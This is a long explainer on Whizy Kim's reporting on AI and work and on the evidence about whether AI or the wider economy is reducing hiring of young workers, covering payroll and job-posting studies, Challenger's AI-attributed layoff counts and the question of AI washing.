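# Whizy Kim's Vox reporting on AI, jobs and young workers

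## Who Whizy Kim is and what she has written about AI and work

Whizy Kim is a journalist who covers technology and business for the newsletter Tech Brew. She was previously a senior reporter at Vox, an American news site known for explainers, which are articles that answer a question in the news with background, data and expert views. During her time at the two outlets, generative AI (software that produces text, images and code on request) has spread, and people have argued over how it affects employment. Much of that argument concerns young people, because they depend most on entry-level jobs, which require little or no experience.

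Whizy Kim wrote about money and work before she covered AI. She was a senior writer on those subjects at Refinery29, a lifestyle and news site aimed at young women, where she covered topics including student debt, Covid relief, professional burnout and the billionaire space race. Vox hired her in March 2022 to cover the power of billionaires and how they use it. *Kim joins Vox to cover billionaires* (Roush, 2022) includes the note to staff from Samantha Oltman, a senior editor at Recode, which was Vox's technology section.

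She was still writing for Vox in March 2024, and Fortune republished one of her Tech Brew articles on 12 June 2026, so she changed employers between those dates. The June article is about AI, but it covers a report on health-care costs by the accounting firm PwC, not employment.

Kim wrote for Vox about the AI business. No Vox article by her on AI and jobs has been found, though she may have written one.

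### The Nvidia explainer

On 7 March 2024 Vox published her explainer on Nvidia, the company that designs most of the chips on which AI systems run. Kim (2024) began by noting that Nvidia was one of only four companies in the world worth more than $2 trillion. Most readers would know the other three, Apple, Microsoft and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Nvidia's market value had grown twentyfold in about five years, from around $100 billion in 2019, and Kim attributed the rise to "the AI craze".

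To show how far Nvidia had pulled ahead, Kim compared its value with two other figures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was worth around $80 billion at the time, a twenty-fifth as much. The market research firm Grand View Research put the global AI market at a little under $200 billion in 2023. The second comparison needs some care because a company's market value is the price investors put on all the profits they expect it to earn, while the size of a market is normally a single year's sales. A chipmaker can therefore be worth ten times its industry's annual sales, and the gap mostly reflects how much future growth investors had already paid for. Kim was also looking ahead when she asked whether Nvidia could hold on to its position.

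Kim's account of Nvidia's rise starts in 1993, when three electrical engineers founded the company to make graphics cards for video games. A graphics card, or GPU, draws three-dimensional scenes on a screen, and a better card draws them faster and in more detail. When Nvidia prepared to sell shares to the public in 1999, it told investors that its success would depend on the growth of software that used 3D graphics. That was true for most of the company's life. Its fortunes changed because GPUs can do a huge number of simple calculations in parallel, which is useful for training AI models as well as drawing scenes. Cryptocurrency mining, which Kim placed between games and AI in the company's history, used the same ability.

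The opening of the explainer covers investors, chips and the products that need them, but not workers. Its figures are also not a safe basis for conclusions about jobs, because Nvidia's share price tracks how much other companies spend on AI and how much more investors expect them to spend. The price would look the same whether those companies used the chips to replace junior staff or to sell something new and hire more junior staff.

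### Exposure, displacement and the other Vox writers

Several of Kim's former colleagues have covered AI and jobs directly, and readers could easily mistake their articles for hers. Eric Levitz wrote Vox's *4 reasons why AI (probably) won’t take your job* (2026), Rachel Cohen Booth wrote a Vox piece addressed to new graduates, and Adam Clark Estes conducted the Vox interview that also appears as MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025).

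Vox's other writers on AI and work do not share a single view, so Kim's cannot be inferred from theirs. According to its subtitle, Levitz's article explains what "the AI jobs panic is missing". Dylan Matthews argued in Vox's *AI is coming for the laptop class* that no part of the labour market is more at risk from rapid improvement in AI than people who work at a laptop, himself included.

Matthews's article also illustrates a distinction that is central to most of this debate. He wrote that the newest AI models were already about as good as people at many programming tasks, which is a claim about *AI exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. He also wrote that new technology companies were hiring fewer workers as a result, and that image generators had cut the demand for freelance graphic design. Those are claims about *displacement*, the loss of a job,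 or of an opening that would have existed, because AI does the work. Giving a model some programming to do can test the claim about exposure, but testing the claims about displacement requires evidence about what employers did and why.

Suppose a junior claims clerk at an insurance company has ten equal tasks each week, and AI could do or help with six of them. The clerk's occupation is 60% exposed, but nothing has happened to the clerk yet. The insurer might keep everyone and settle claims faster, in which case exposure is high but no one is displaced. It might replace the clerk with the software. Or it might keep the clerk but not hire another one next year.

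That last outcome matters most for entry-level jobs, and it is the hardest to observe. Nobody loses a job, so layoff counts don't include it, and the person who would have been hired never learns that the job might have existed. To measure the loss, researchers have to estimate how many openings there would have been without AI. They usually compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which works only if nothing else hit the exposed occupations harder at the same time. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job postings fell further in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think this timing fits rising interest rates better.

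Vox's *How AI is coming for your job*, published on 1 September 2025, also covers young workers, but its byline is unconfirmed, and its subject alone is not enough reason to credit it to Kim. According to a summary on JobRipper, a site about AI and careers, it describes computer science graduates who followed the advice to learn to code and now cannot find work, and companies that openly plan for smaller workforces and automate tasks they once gave to junior staff. It also describes employers and applicants using AI against each other in hiring, which frustrates both.

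Complaints about AI in hiring are different from complaints about AI replacing workers. A graduate rejected by an automated filter may be competing for a job that is safe from automation. AI has changed how the employer chooses whom to hire, but the number of jobs may be the same.

### "AI is changing how you get—and keep—your job"

Only one article on AI and work is certainly Kim's, and it is about how employers choose workers. She wrote it for Tech Brew after she had left Vox. Tech Brew lists it as "AI is changing how you get—and keep—your job", among her pieces on home robots, in-car assistants and Google's advertising. It dates from about the last week of October 2026, since the news behind it broke on 26 October and it appears on her page just below articles from the end of that month.

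Her main case is Proton, the company behind the encrypted email service Proton Mail. The article's summary presents Proton's decision to "re-interview" its existing staff as "the sharpest example yet of how AI is changing how we're evaluated" at work. This is a claim about how workers are evaluated, not about AI eliminating jobs.

The technology news site 404 Media had broken the story in *Proton To 'Re-Interview' Staff About AI* (Cox, 2026), which reported on a leaked email telling Proton employees that the company would interview some of them again about how they used AI. Proton called these re-interviews "consequential". Bot Mutiny's *Proton Re-Interviews Staff About AI Use* (2026), a blog post based on Cox's report, describes the procedure. The interviewers would come from outside an employee's own team and reporting line, and some would be leaders whom the company considered strong in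 AI. They would write up their assessments for a wider review of the organisation, which might change people's roles, responsibilities or "continued employment". Proton wanted people who could turn AI's capabilities into better products and new ways of working, and who would do so with curiosity, judgment and urgency.

Losing a job this way would not necessarily count as displacement. If Proton dismissed an engineer for using AI badly and replaced them with someone who used it well, it would still employ a person in that job but would require a different skill. This could help or hurt young applicants. A recent graduate may be more at ease with the tools than a fifty-year-old colleague, but has less experience to draw on when judging their output.

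A remark by Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, bears more directly on newcomers. Constantin (2026), in *Proton CEO*, quoted him in the headline as saying, "This will be the last year that we hire engineers". She also reported that Proton denied planning layoffs. Both statements could be true, since a company can keep all its engineers and still stop hiring people who are starting their careers. If it stops because AI writes the code, those people have been displaced, but layoff figures don't record it. Yen was describing an intention, though, and companies often revise their hiring plans.

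Proton cancelled the re-interviews in the same week it announced them. *Proton's CEO Cancels AI 'Re-Interviews'* (Cox, 2026) reports that Yen called them off on 30 October, before the first were due to begin on 4 November. He did so after 404 Media had published an investigation into how hard he was pushing AI across the company despite security concerns, and into what it described as a culture of fear among staff. Kim's sharpest example is therefore good evidence of what one company's management wanted to do and of how badly the plan was received once it became public, but much weaker evidence that employers now decide who keeps a job in this way.

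## Is AI or the wider economy keeping young people out of work?

In the first quarter of 2026, the unemployment rate for recent graduates in the United States (people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher) was 5.7%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported by Quartz (2026). The national rate was about 4.2%, according to JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*. In the same quarter, 41.5% of recent graduates were working in jobs that don't require a degree, down from the 42.5% that the New York Fed reported for the end of 2025, the highest share since 2020. Poleg's *Graduate unemployment* charts the unemployment series up to June 2026, when recent graduates still had a higher rate than workers as a whole.

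The unemployment rate for graduates has been above the national rate for five years, so the gap opened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI can't have started the problem, though it could have made it worse. Unemployment rates alone can't settle whether it did, because they are the same whether an employer bought software to do a graduate's work or stopped hiring for other reasons.

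### The case that AI is to blame

The strongest evidence that AI is keeping young people out of work comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million American workers. The three Stanford economists followed a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at these firms.

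The economists matched each job title to a standard occupation. They sorted the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, using scores for how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They then tracked employment in each group by age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

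Stanford's headline figure, 19%, is a *relative decline*, a fall measured against a comparison group. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and another 100 work in other jobs. A few years later, there are 94 in the exposed jobs and 108 in the others. The exposed jobs have lost 6% of their young workers, but they would have 108 if they had grown like the other jobs. Since 94 is 13% less than 108, the relative decline is 13%. Of the 14-job shortfall, six are jobs that disappeared and eight are jobs that would have been added if the exposed occupations had kept pace. The same calculation with the Stanford figures, 89 against 110, gives 19%.

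*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a relative decline of 13% in its first version, in August 2025, and raised the headline figure to 16% in November. Both figures came from a stricter method, which compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. If a bank cuts hiring by a tenth in every department, this method does not register the cut. It registers a decline only if the bank hires fewer junior analysts, say, while hiring as many security guards as before. This helps rule out the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for companies that were struggling anyway.

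The 19% figure has no such adjustment, so comparing it with the original 13% is misleading. By the simpler measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the following year. The stricter method became less reliable after the economists improved how they matched jobs to occupations. It still points to a decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but its precision varies with the sample of firms.

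AI explains several details better than a general slump does. Older workers in the same exposed occupations show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers comes from reduced hiring. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs, and that drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, but there was no similar pattern where users mostly had it help with their own work. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that difference.

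Government data offer some support. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by field of study. Among those whose degrees were most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. The Stanford economists found little change in base pay, but the two results are compatible, because pay for junior programmers can hold steady while some computer science graduates take worse-paid work elsewhere.

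### The case that interest rates are to blame

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argued that the timing doesn't fit AI as the cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in AI not being blamed for youth unemployment, but their argument rests mainly on dates that others can check. They analysed more than 238 million American job postings from September 2019 to August 2025, and ranked occupations by exposure to AI using the same scores as the Stanford team.

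Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, and ChatGPT did not appear until November. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow and to fund projects that take years to make a profit, so companies put off expanding and stop hiring. Employment falls later, as people leave and nobody replaces them.

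Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubted that companies could have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. In software engineering and customer service, almost half of the decline in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, which had the privacy and security assurances that large companies wanted, didn't come out until the end of August. ChatGPT also often made things up, which made it a poor basis for redesigning a workforce in six months.

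Higher interest rates would hurt AI-exposed occupations more if those occupations were concentrated in industries that rely more on cheap capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed group were in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed group. Job postings for exposed occupations also fell further than other postings in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

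A hiring slowdown can make it look as though employers are singling out young workers even when they aren't. If an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or leaves for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The group aged 26 to 30 stays at 500 because it loses its 30-year-olds but gains the 25-year-olds. Iscenko and Curto Millet therefore expected a general hiring freeze to produce much the same age pattern as the Stanford data. They also found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel.

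The United States has since had a *low-hire, low-fire market*, in which companies lay off few people but also hire few, and newcomers struggle most. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulties to this market. Hiring is low across industries, including those that employ few young graduates. The information sector, which has lost jobs and is supposed to be especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

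### The Stanford reply

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which had a good answer on interest rates. Using estimates by the economist Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, they found that jobs more exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Young people in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse both in occupations with above-average sensitivity to rates and in those with below-average sensitivity.

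Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same work by Zens and colleagues for the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks harder. But in 2020, when that work was published, "easily automated" mostly described routine work, whereas language models write text and code. The Stanford researchers acknowledge in the August version of their paper that the estimates by Zens and colleagues may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs, because they come from rate changes before 2020 that worked mainly through industries producing goods. With that limitation, adjusting for interest rates barely changes the Stanford result. Young people's employment in the most exposed group still fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed.

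The Stanford economists conceded much of the objection about timing. In their within-firm comparison, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other causes were probably at least partly responsible for the earlier falls. The later date makes the AI explanation more plausible, since companies had longer to adopt the technology, but it also makes the effect smaller. The fall in young people's employment in 2022 and 2023 is no longer good evidence of an AI effect.

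The February reply did not address the ageing problem, and a simple comparison with young people in other jobs doesn't remove it. A warehouse worker hired at 19 enters the 22-to-25 group on turning 22, but a junior accountant usually has to finish a degree and be hired first. A hiring freeze therefore shrinks the group faster in graduate occupations, which tend to be more exposed to AI. In the August version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded that they saw a similar divergence in jobs that did not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the figures for that age group were more volatile. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that ageing explains everything, but it doesn't show how much of the 19% ageing explains.

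### Other evidence on hiring

In May 2026, the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics published its own test, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, by Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa. They used a measure of exposure that gives most weight to tasks people already use AI to automate. For each quarter, they compared how much postings for more and less exposed occupations differed from their levels in the last quarter before ChatGPT's release. If AI had caused the difference between the two groups, their postings should have moved together before the release and diverged afterwards.

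They had begun to separate before 2022. There was no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Junior and senior postings in exposed occupations also moved broadly in parallel. The three economists concluded that AI may have contributed to the slowdown in hiring but was not the main cause.

If the gap began to open before 2022, it began before the Federal Reserve's first increase, so interest rates can't be the whole explanation either. A stable gap in job postings is also compatible with a growing gap in employment. If an employer cuts its graduate hiring from ten a year to eight, the difference in hiring stays at two, but the shortfall in young workers grows by two each year until the first graduates it didn't hire would have been too old to count. The New York Fed result is therefore stronger evidence against an AI effect that is still accelerating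 than against a steady one.

Broader studies have found little change. The Budget Lab at Yale measured whether Americans had moved between occupations unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers' article for Brookings, reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than after the arrival of computers or the internet, but this had begun before ChatGPT. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

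This doesn't contradict the Stanford study, which also found no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, and losses in exposed jobs cut that group's employment by about 6%. That is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would be hard to see in national totals but could matter a great deal to people leaving university. The Yale co-authors said their method might miss small effects, though it would detect large ones.

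In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) used detailed national data to compare how workers and workplaces that had adopted AI changed over time with how others did. Iscenko and Curto Millet summarise the results as "precise zeros" for individuals' earnings and hours, meaning that the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or eliminate jobs at an unusual rate. Humlum and Vestergaard did find a decline in employment among early-career workers, as in the United States, but their comparison indicated that AI did not cause it. This evidence is more direct than an exposure score because it is based on actual use of AI. However, the study is from 2025, and companies have since had better models and more time to reorganise.

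*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), a larger American study of AI adoption, found that companies that spent heavily on AI hired *more* young people. For 21,559 firms, it linked payment records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, to employment histories that Revelio Labs had assembled from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The study classed the third of adopters with the highest spending per employee as "high-intensity". Those firms spent about $34 per employee each month, compared with less than $3 at the others.

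Over the two years after adoption, the high-intensity firms employed on average 10.2% more people than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and 12% more entry-level workers. Neither number changed significantly at the other adopters, although entry-level workers became a slightly smaller share of their staff.

But firms that buy a lot of AI differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. A start-up that has just raised $20 million might hire ten people and give them all expensive coding tools. The investors' money would have caused the rise in both headcount and AI spending. In the Ramp data, 34% of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. The typical high-intensity firm had already been growing by 8.9% a year, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted.

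Kharazian and colleagues knew this, so they compared early adopters with firms that would adopt later and spend similar amounts. That comparison is much fairer, but it can't account for why one start-up bought AI in March and another in October. If the first bought it because it had just won a big contract, it would have hired more people anyway. For the high-intensity firms, total employment also differed significantly from the comparison group in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, which suggests that the two groups' employment trends already differed somewhat. The companies are also small, averaging 27 employees, about ten of them entry-level, so a 12% increase is roughly one extra junior employee per firm. ADP's sample leans towards larger employers, so start-ups could be hiring more young people while big companies hire fewer.

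*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports on a New York Fed survey of businesses in its region, in which about 15% of service firms had hired fewer workers because of AI and about 13% had hired more. These are shares of firms, not jobs, so the net effect on hiring could depend on a few large employers. Over a third of the service firms that used AI had retrained workers. This fits the theme of Kim's Tech Brew article, that AI is changing what employers look for in staff, better than it fits a collapse in hiring.

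Remote work may also be part of the explanation. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais estimated that it could explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. They reason that beginners are harder to train from a distance, so companies with scattered teams prefer experienced people. AI can often help with jobs that people can do from home, so the two causes are hard to separate. After adjusting for remote work, the Stanford economists still found a relative decline of about 15 percentage points in the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 18 without the adjustment.

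### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that AI has not caused mass unemployment, that young people are having a hard time, and that the problem is mainly a lack of hiring. They disagree about why the Stanford gap kept widening until June 2026, even though interest rates had stopped rising and then fallen. A brief hiring freeze in 2022 can't easily explain this, because a person who missed out on a job at 22 that year is now 26 and no longer in the age group. The economic explanation works only if hiring stayed weak in exposed occupations for some other reason, such as remote work or a lasting reluctance to hire. The continued widening is the best argument that AI now plays some part.

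They also disagree about how to treat education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative decline in the most exposed jobs shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points and was only weakly significant. If something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. But if AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists were trying to measure. These explanations are hard to tell apart in the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

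Job postings and payroll data point to different conclusions about whether employers have turned away from beginners in particular. Junior and senior advertisements fell together, but the payroll data show a gap only among the young. Advertisements don't show who got the job, and a company might fill a "junior" role with an experienced 30-year-old who would once have applied for something better. The payroll records include employees' ages, but cover only firms that use ADP.

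That last limitation may be the most serious. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs grew by about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it grew by only about 2 points, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it comes from revisions to the survey's population weights. More recently, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined government data for the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work, and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared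 with older graduates or with young people without a degree.

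## How far to believe layoffs blamed on AI

Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. An employer ought to know why it is letting people go, so these *AI-attributed layoffs* look like more direct evidence than anything economists can infer from payrolls and job postings. But employers have reasons to prefer one explanation to another, and "because of AI" can mean several things.

### The Challenger count

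The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. The reasons in its *Challenger Report* (2025) include restructuring, market conditions, AI, and store, unit or department closings.

Employers first cited AI as a reason for job cuts in May 2023, when they cited it for 3,900. They cited it for about 17,000 cuts across 2023 and 2024, and for 54,836 in 2025. The latest monthly figure, for November 2026, is 20,992, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

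| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

AI's share of announced job cuts was more than four times as high in the first 11 months of 2026 as in 2025, partly because cuts for all other reasons halved compared with the same months of 2025. Government employers announced 308,167 cuts in 2025, according to CME Group, as the Trump administration slashed federal jobs. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports only 23,794 government cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. If employers had announced as many cuts overall as they did a year earlier, the same 142,393 AI-attributed cuts would have made up about 12% of the total.

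Even the full Challenger total is small beside the official figure for layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) estimates that American employers laid off or discharged workers 21.2 million times in 2025. Challenger's total for that year equals 5.7% of that figure, and its AI-attributed cuts equal 0.26%. The bureau counted 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in July 2026. Eleven months at that rate would come to almost 19 million, so the AI-attributed cuts announced in 2026 would still equal less than 1% of layoffs and discharges.

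These percentages give a sense of scale, but they aren't true shares because the two counts cover different things. The official figure includes people fired for poor work and seasonal staff whose jobs have ended. Challenger tracks only public announcements, and most of the announced cuts haven't happened yet, as Recruiting News Network points out. Challenger's count also includes overseas jobs at American multinationals.

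Challenger does not check whether the reason an employer gives is the real one, and its wording can obscure this. In its November 2025 report, Challenger first says that employers cited AI for 6,280 cuts that month, then that AI "is responsible for" 54,694 cuts that year. The yearly figure, too, only counts cuts for which employers cited AI.

Cuts are also hard to sort by reason when an employer gives more than one. Suppose an insurer closes a call centre with 500 staff because sales are down, the lease is expiring and a chatbot now answers half the calls. Counting all 500 jobs under AI would overstate its effect, and counting them under closings would hide it. Challenger's categories don't appear to overlap, since Human Resources Director adds November's AI cuts to those attributed to economic conditions to get 61% of the month's total.

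One large announcement can therefore move the AI figure a long way. AI-attributed cuts rose almost seventeenfold between October and November 2026, and AI can't have improved enough in a month to explain that. In November, Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI, according to *Human Resources Director*. Consumer products companies announced more cuts that month than any other industry, and Ohio, Procter & Gamble's home state, had more than any other state. Much of the November jump may come from this one plan, which has four years to run and could still change.

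### Three meanings of "because of AI"

A company that blames AI for job cuts may mean that AI already does the work, that it expects AI to do the work, or that it needs the money to pay for AI. Only the first describes displacement that has already happened.

Salesforce, which sells business software, claimed that AI was already doing the work of some of its support staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had cut customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". The company explained that its AI agents had reduced the number of cases support staff had to handle, so it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. It had also moved hundreds of employees to other departments. So not all of the 4,000 lost support jobs were layoffs. Salesforce also sells these AI agents, so it has a reason to advertise how much work they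 can do. Still, Benioff's claim could be tested against Salesforce's records of how many cases its software resolves and how many reach a person.

An employer can sincerely expect AI to replace workers and still be cutting jobs for another reason. In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that as AI made the company more efficient over the next few years, "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce". When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, many people linked them to his forecast. But Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven", at least for the time being, and blamed the layers of management that Amazon had added as it grew.

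IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (2026) reports that some companies rehired people after AI didn't produce the savings they had expected. AI did cause those layoffs, in the sense that the companies wouldn't have made them without it, but the software could not replace the workers.

Meta is the clearest case of a company under pressure to pay for AI. In April 2026 it told staff that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. In January it had forecast that its capital spending would rise by at least 60% in 2026, which it attributed to "increased investment to support our Meta Superintelligence Labs efforts" and its core business. Axios's *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) connects the layoffs to those costs and to investors' worries about them. Meta's quoted statement is only about the spending, so the link to the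 layoffs is Axios's interpretation.

The layoffs could pay for only a small part of Meta's planned capital spending, which was as much as $135 billion. If each of the 8,000 employees cost the company $400,000 a year, it would save $3.2 billion, or about 2% of that amount. The savings would make more difference to free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investments), which Axios reported would probably fall by 83%. The cuts make more sense as a way to protect profits and reassure shareholders than as a way to fund data centres.

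A company can also have two of these motives at once. Tech Brew (2026), in an article whose byline is unconfirmed, attributed Meta's cuts both to the cost of AI and to the expectation that smaller teams could do more with it. According to eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Spending Spree Puts Meta Jobs Under Pressure* (2026), Meta has argued that AI will amplify its employees' work rather than replace them. Kim's Proton article doesn't quite fit any of the three meanings, because the employees in it were at risk for using AI badly, whether or not AI could do their work.

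### The case that companies are AI washing

*AI washing* means blaming AI for job cuts that a company made mainly for other reasons. Chief executives may be tempted to do this because it makes the cuts sound like progress, whereas citing weak sales would worry investors and citing overhiring would mean admitting a mistake. The Star's *Is AI replacing tech workers or providing an excuse for job cuts?* (2026) observes that technology executives have been quick to give AI as the reason for layoffs even when other factors may be involved.

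Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Meta grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 87,000 in the autumn of 2022. When it cut 11,000 jobs that November, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had expected the pandemic surge in online business to last, and told staff, "I got this wrong". These cuts came three weeks before ChatGPT was released. Three years later, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that produces the count, told Bloomberg (*US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years*, 2025) that some industries were still correcting after the pandemic boom.

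Pandemic overhiring becomes a weaker explanation for layoffs as time passes. Meta cut more than 20,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, which should have left it with about 66,000 people. But if 8,000 was a tenth of its workforce in April 2026, it had about 80,000 people, so it must have hired many more than it lost in between. It may have overhired again, but the pandemic is a poor explanation for that.

Investors sometimes reward companies for cutting costs. Meta's share price rose by 23% in a day in February 2023, after Zuckerberg promised a "year of efficiency". However, Meta had also reported better sales than investors expected and announced that it would buy back $40 billion of its own shares, so layoffs don't explain the whole rise. The example also shows only that investors like lower costs. For AI washing to raise a company's share price, investors would have to like job cuts *more* when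 the company attributes them to AI, and Meta's rise isn't evidence that they do.

Companies may also copy one another. Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor at Stanford's business school, described the technology layoffs of 2022 as "social contagion", meaning that companies were cutting jobs because others were. If he was right, companies could copy one another's explanations for layoffs too. It's hard to tell from the Challenger figures whether this is happening with AI. Announcements come in bursts, as they would if companies were copying one another, but bursts would also occur if many companies got access to better AI at about the same time, or if one very large employer announced a plan.

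National figures show no sign of mass replacement by AI. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the layoff rate in October 2026 was 1%, near its historic low. Job openings in finance and insurance rose by 162,000 that month. In November insurers announced 5,711 cuts, more than in any other month on record, and Allstate cited AI as one factor in its cuts. If AI were making insurance workers redundant on a large scale, a rise in openings would be surprising. But the category also includes banks, and its figures are erratic. Openings had also risen by 184,000 in January 2026, after a very low December.

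This evidence counts against the claim that AI is replacing workers on a large scale, but it can't show that any particular company is lying when it blames AI for layoffs. Layoffs blamed on AI are such a small share of the total that AI could have caused all of them without much changing the national layoff rate.

A more useful test is whether the company can say which work AI has taken over. According to the same Human Resources Director article, an AI plan that doesn't specify the work it redesigns "looks a lot like plain cost cutting". Salesforce does fairly well on this test because it identifies a department and a kind of task. A company that announces a 10% cut across every department and mentions AI in the press release does badly.

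### What the count misses

Some companies do report that AI has taken over work, and companies outside Salesforce's industry now blame AI for cuts too. Andy Challenger said that the employers citing AI in November 2026 were consumer product makers and insurers as well as technology companies. The argument about pandemic overhiring is mainly about technology companies, so it applies less well to a maker of detergent and nappies. These employers were also tying AI to long-term plans for how they would get work done. That sounds more like what they expect AI to do than what it has already done, but it seems unlikely that a company would invent a plan running to 2030 just to excuse layoffs.

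The Challenger count can also be too low. An employer that replaces staff with AI may call the change a restructuring, especially if it fears a backlash from customers or remaining employees. Challenger would then list the cuts under the wrong heading, or miss them if the employer made no public announcement.

The largest omission from layoff counts is jobs that employers never advertise. Besides laying off 8,000 people, Meta dropped plans to fill 6,000 open roles, according to Outlook Respawn's *Meta Layoffs 2026* (2026). Meta therefore has 14,000 fewer jobs than it had planned, but a layoff count includes only 8,000 of them. Layoff counts also omit the jobs Salesforce cut by not replacing support engineers who left.

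Young people's difficulties come mainly from a lack of hiring, so the number of layoffs blamed on AI could be exaggerated and still understate AI's effect on entry-level jobs.
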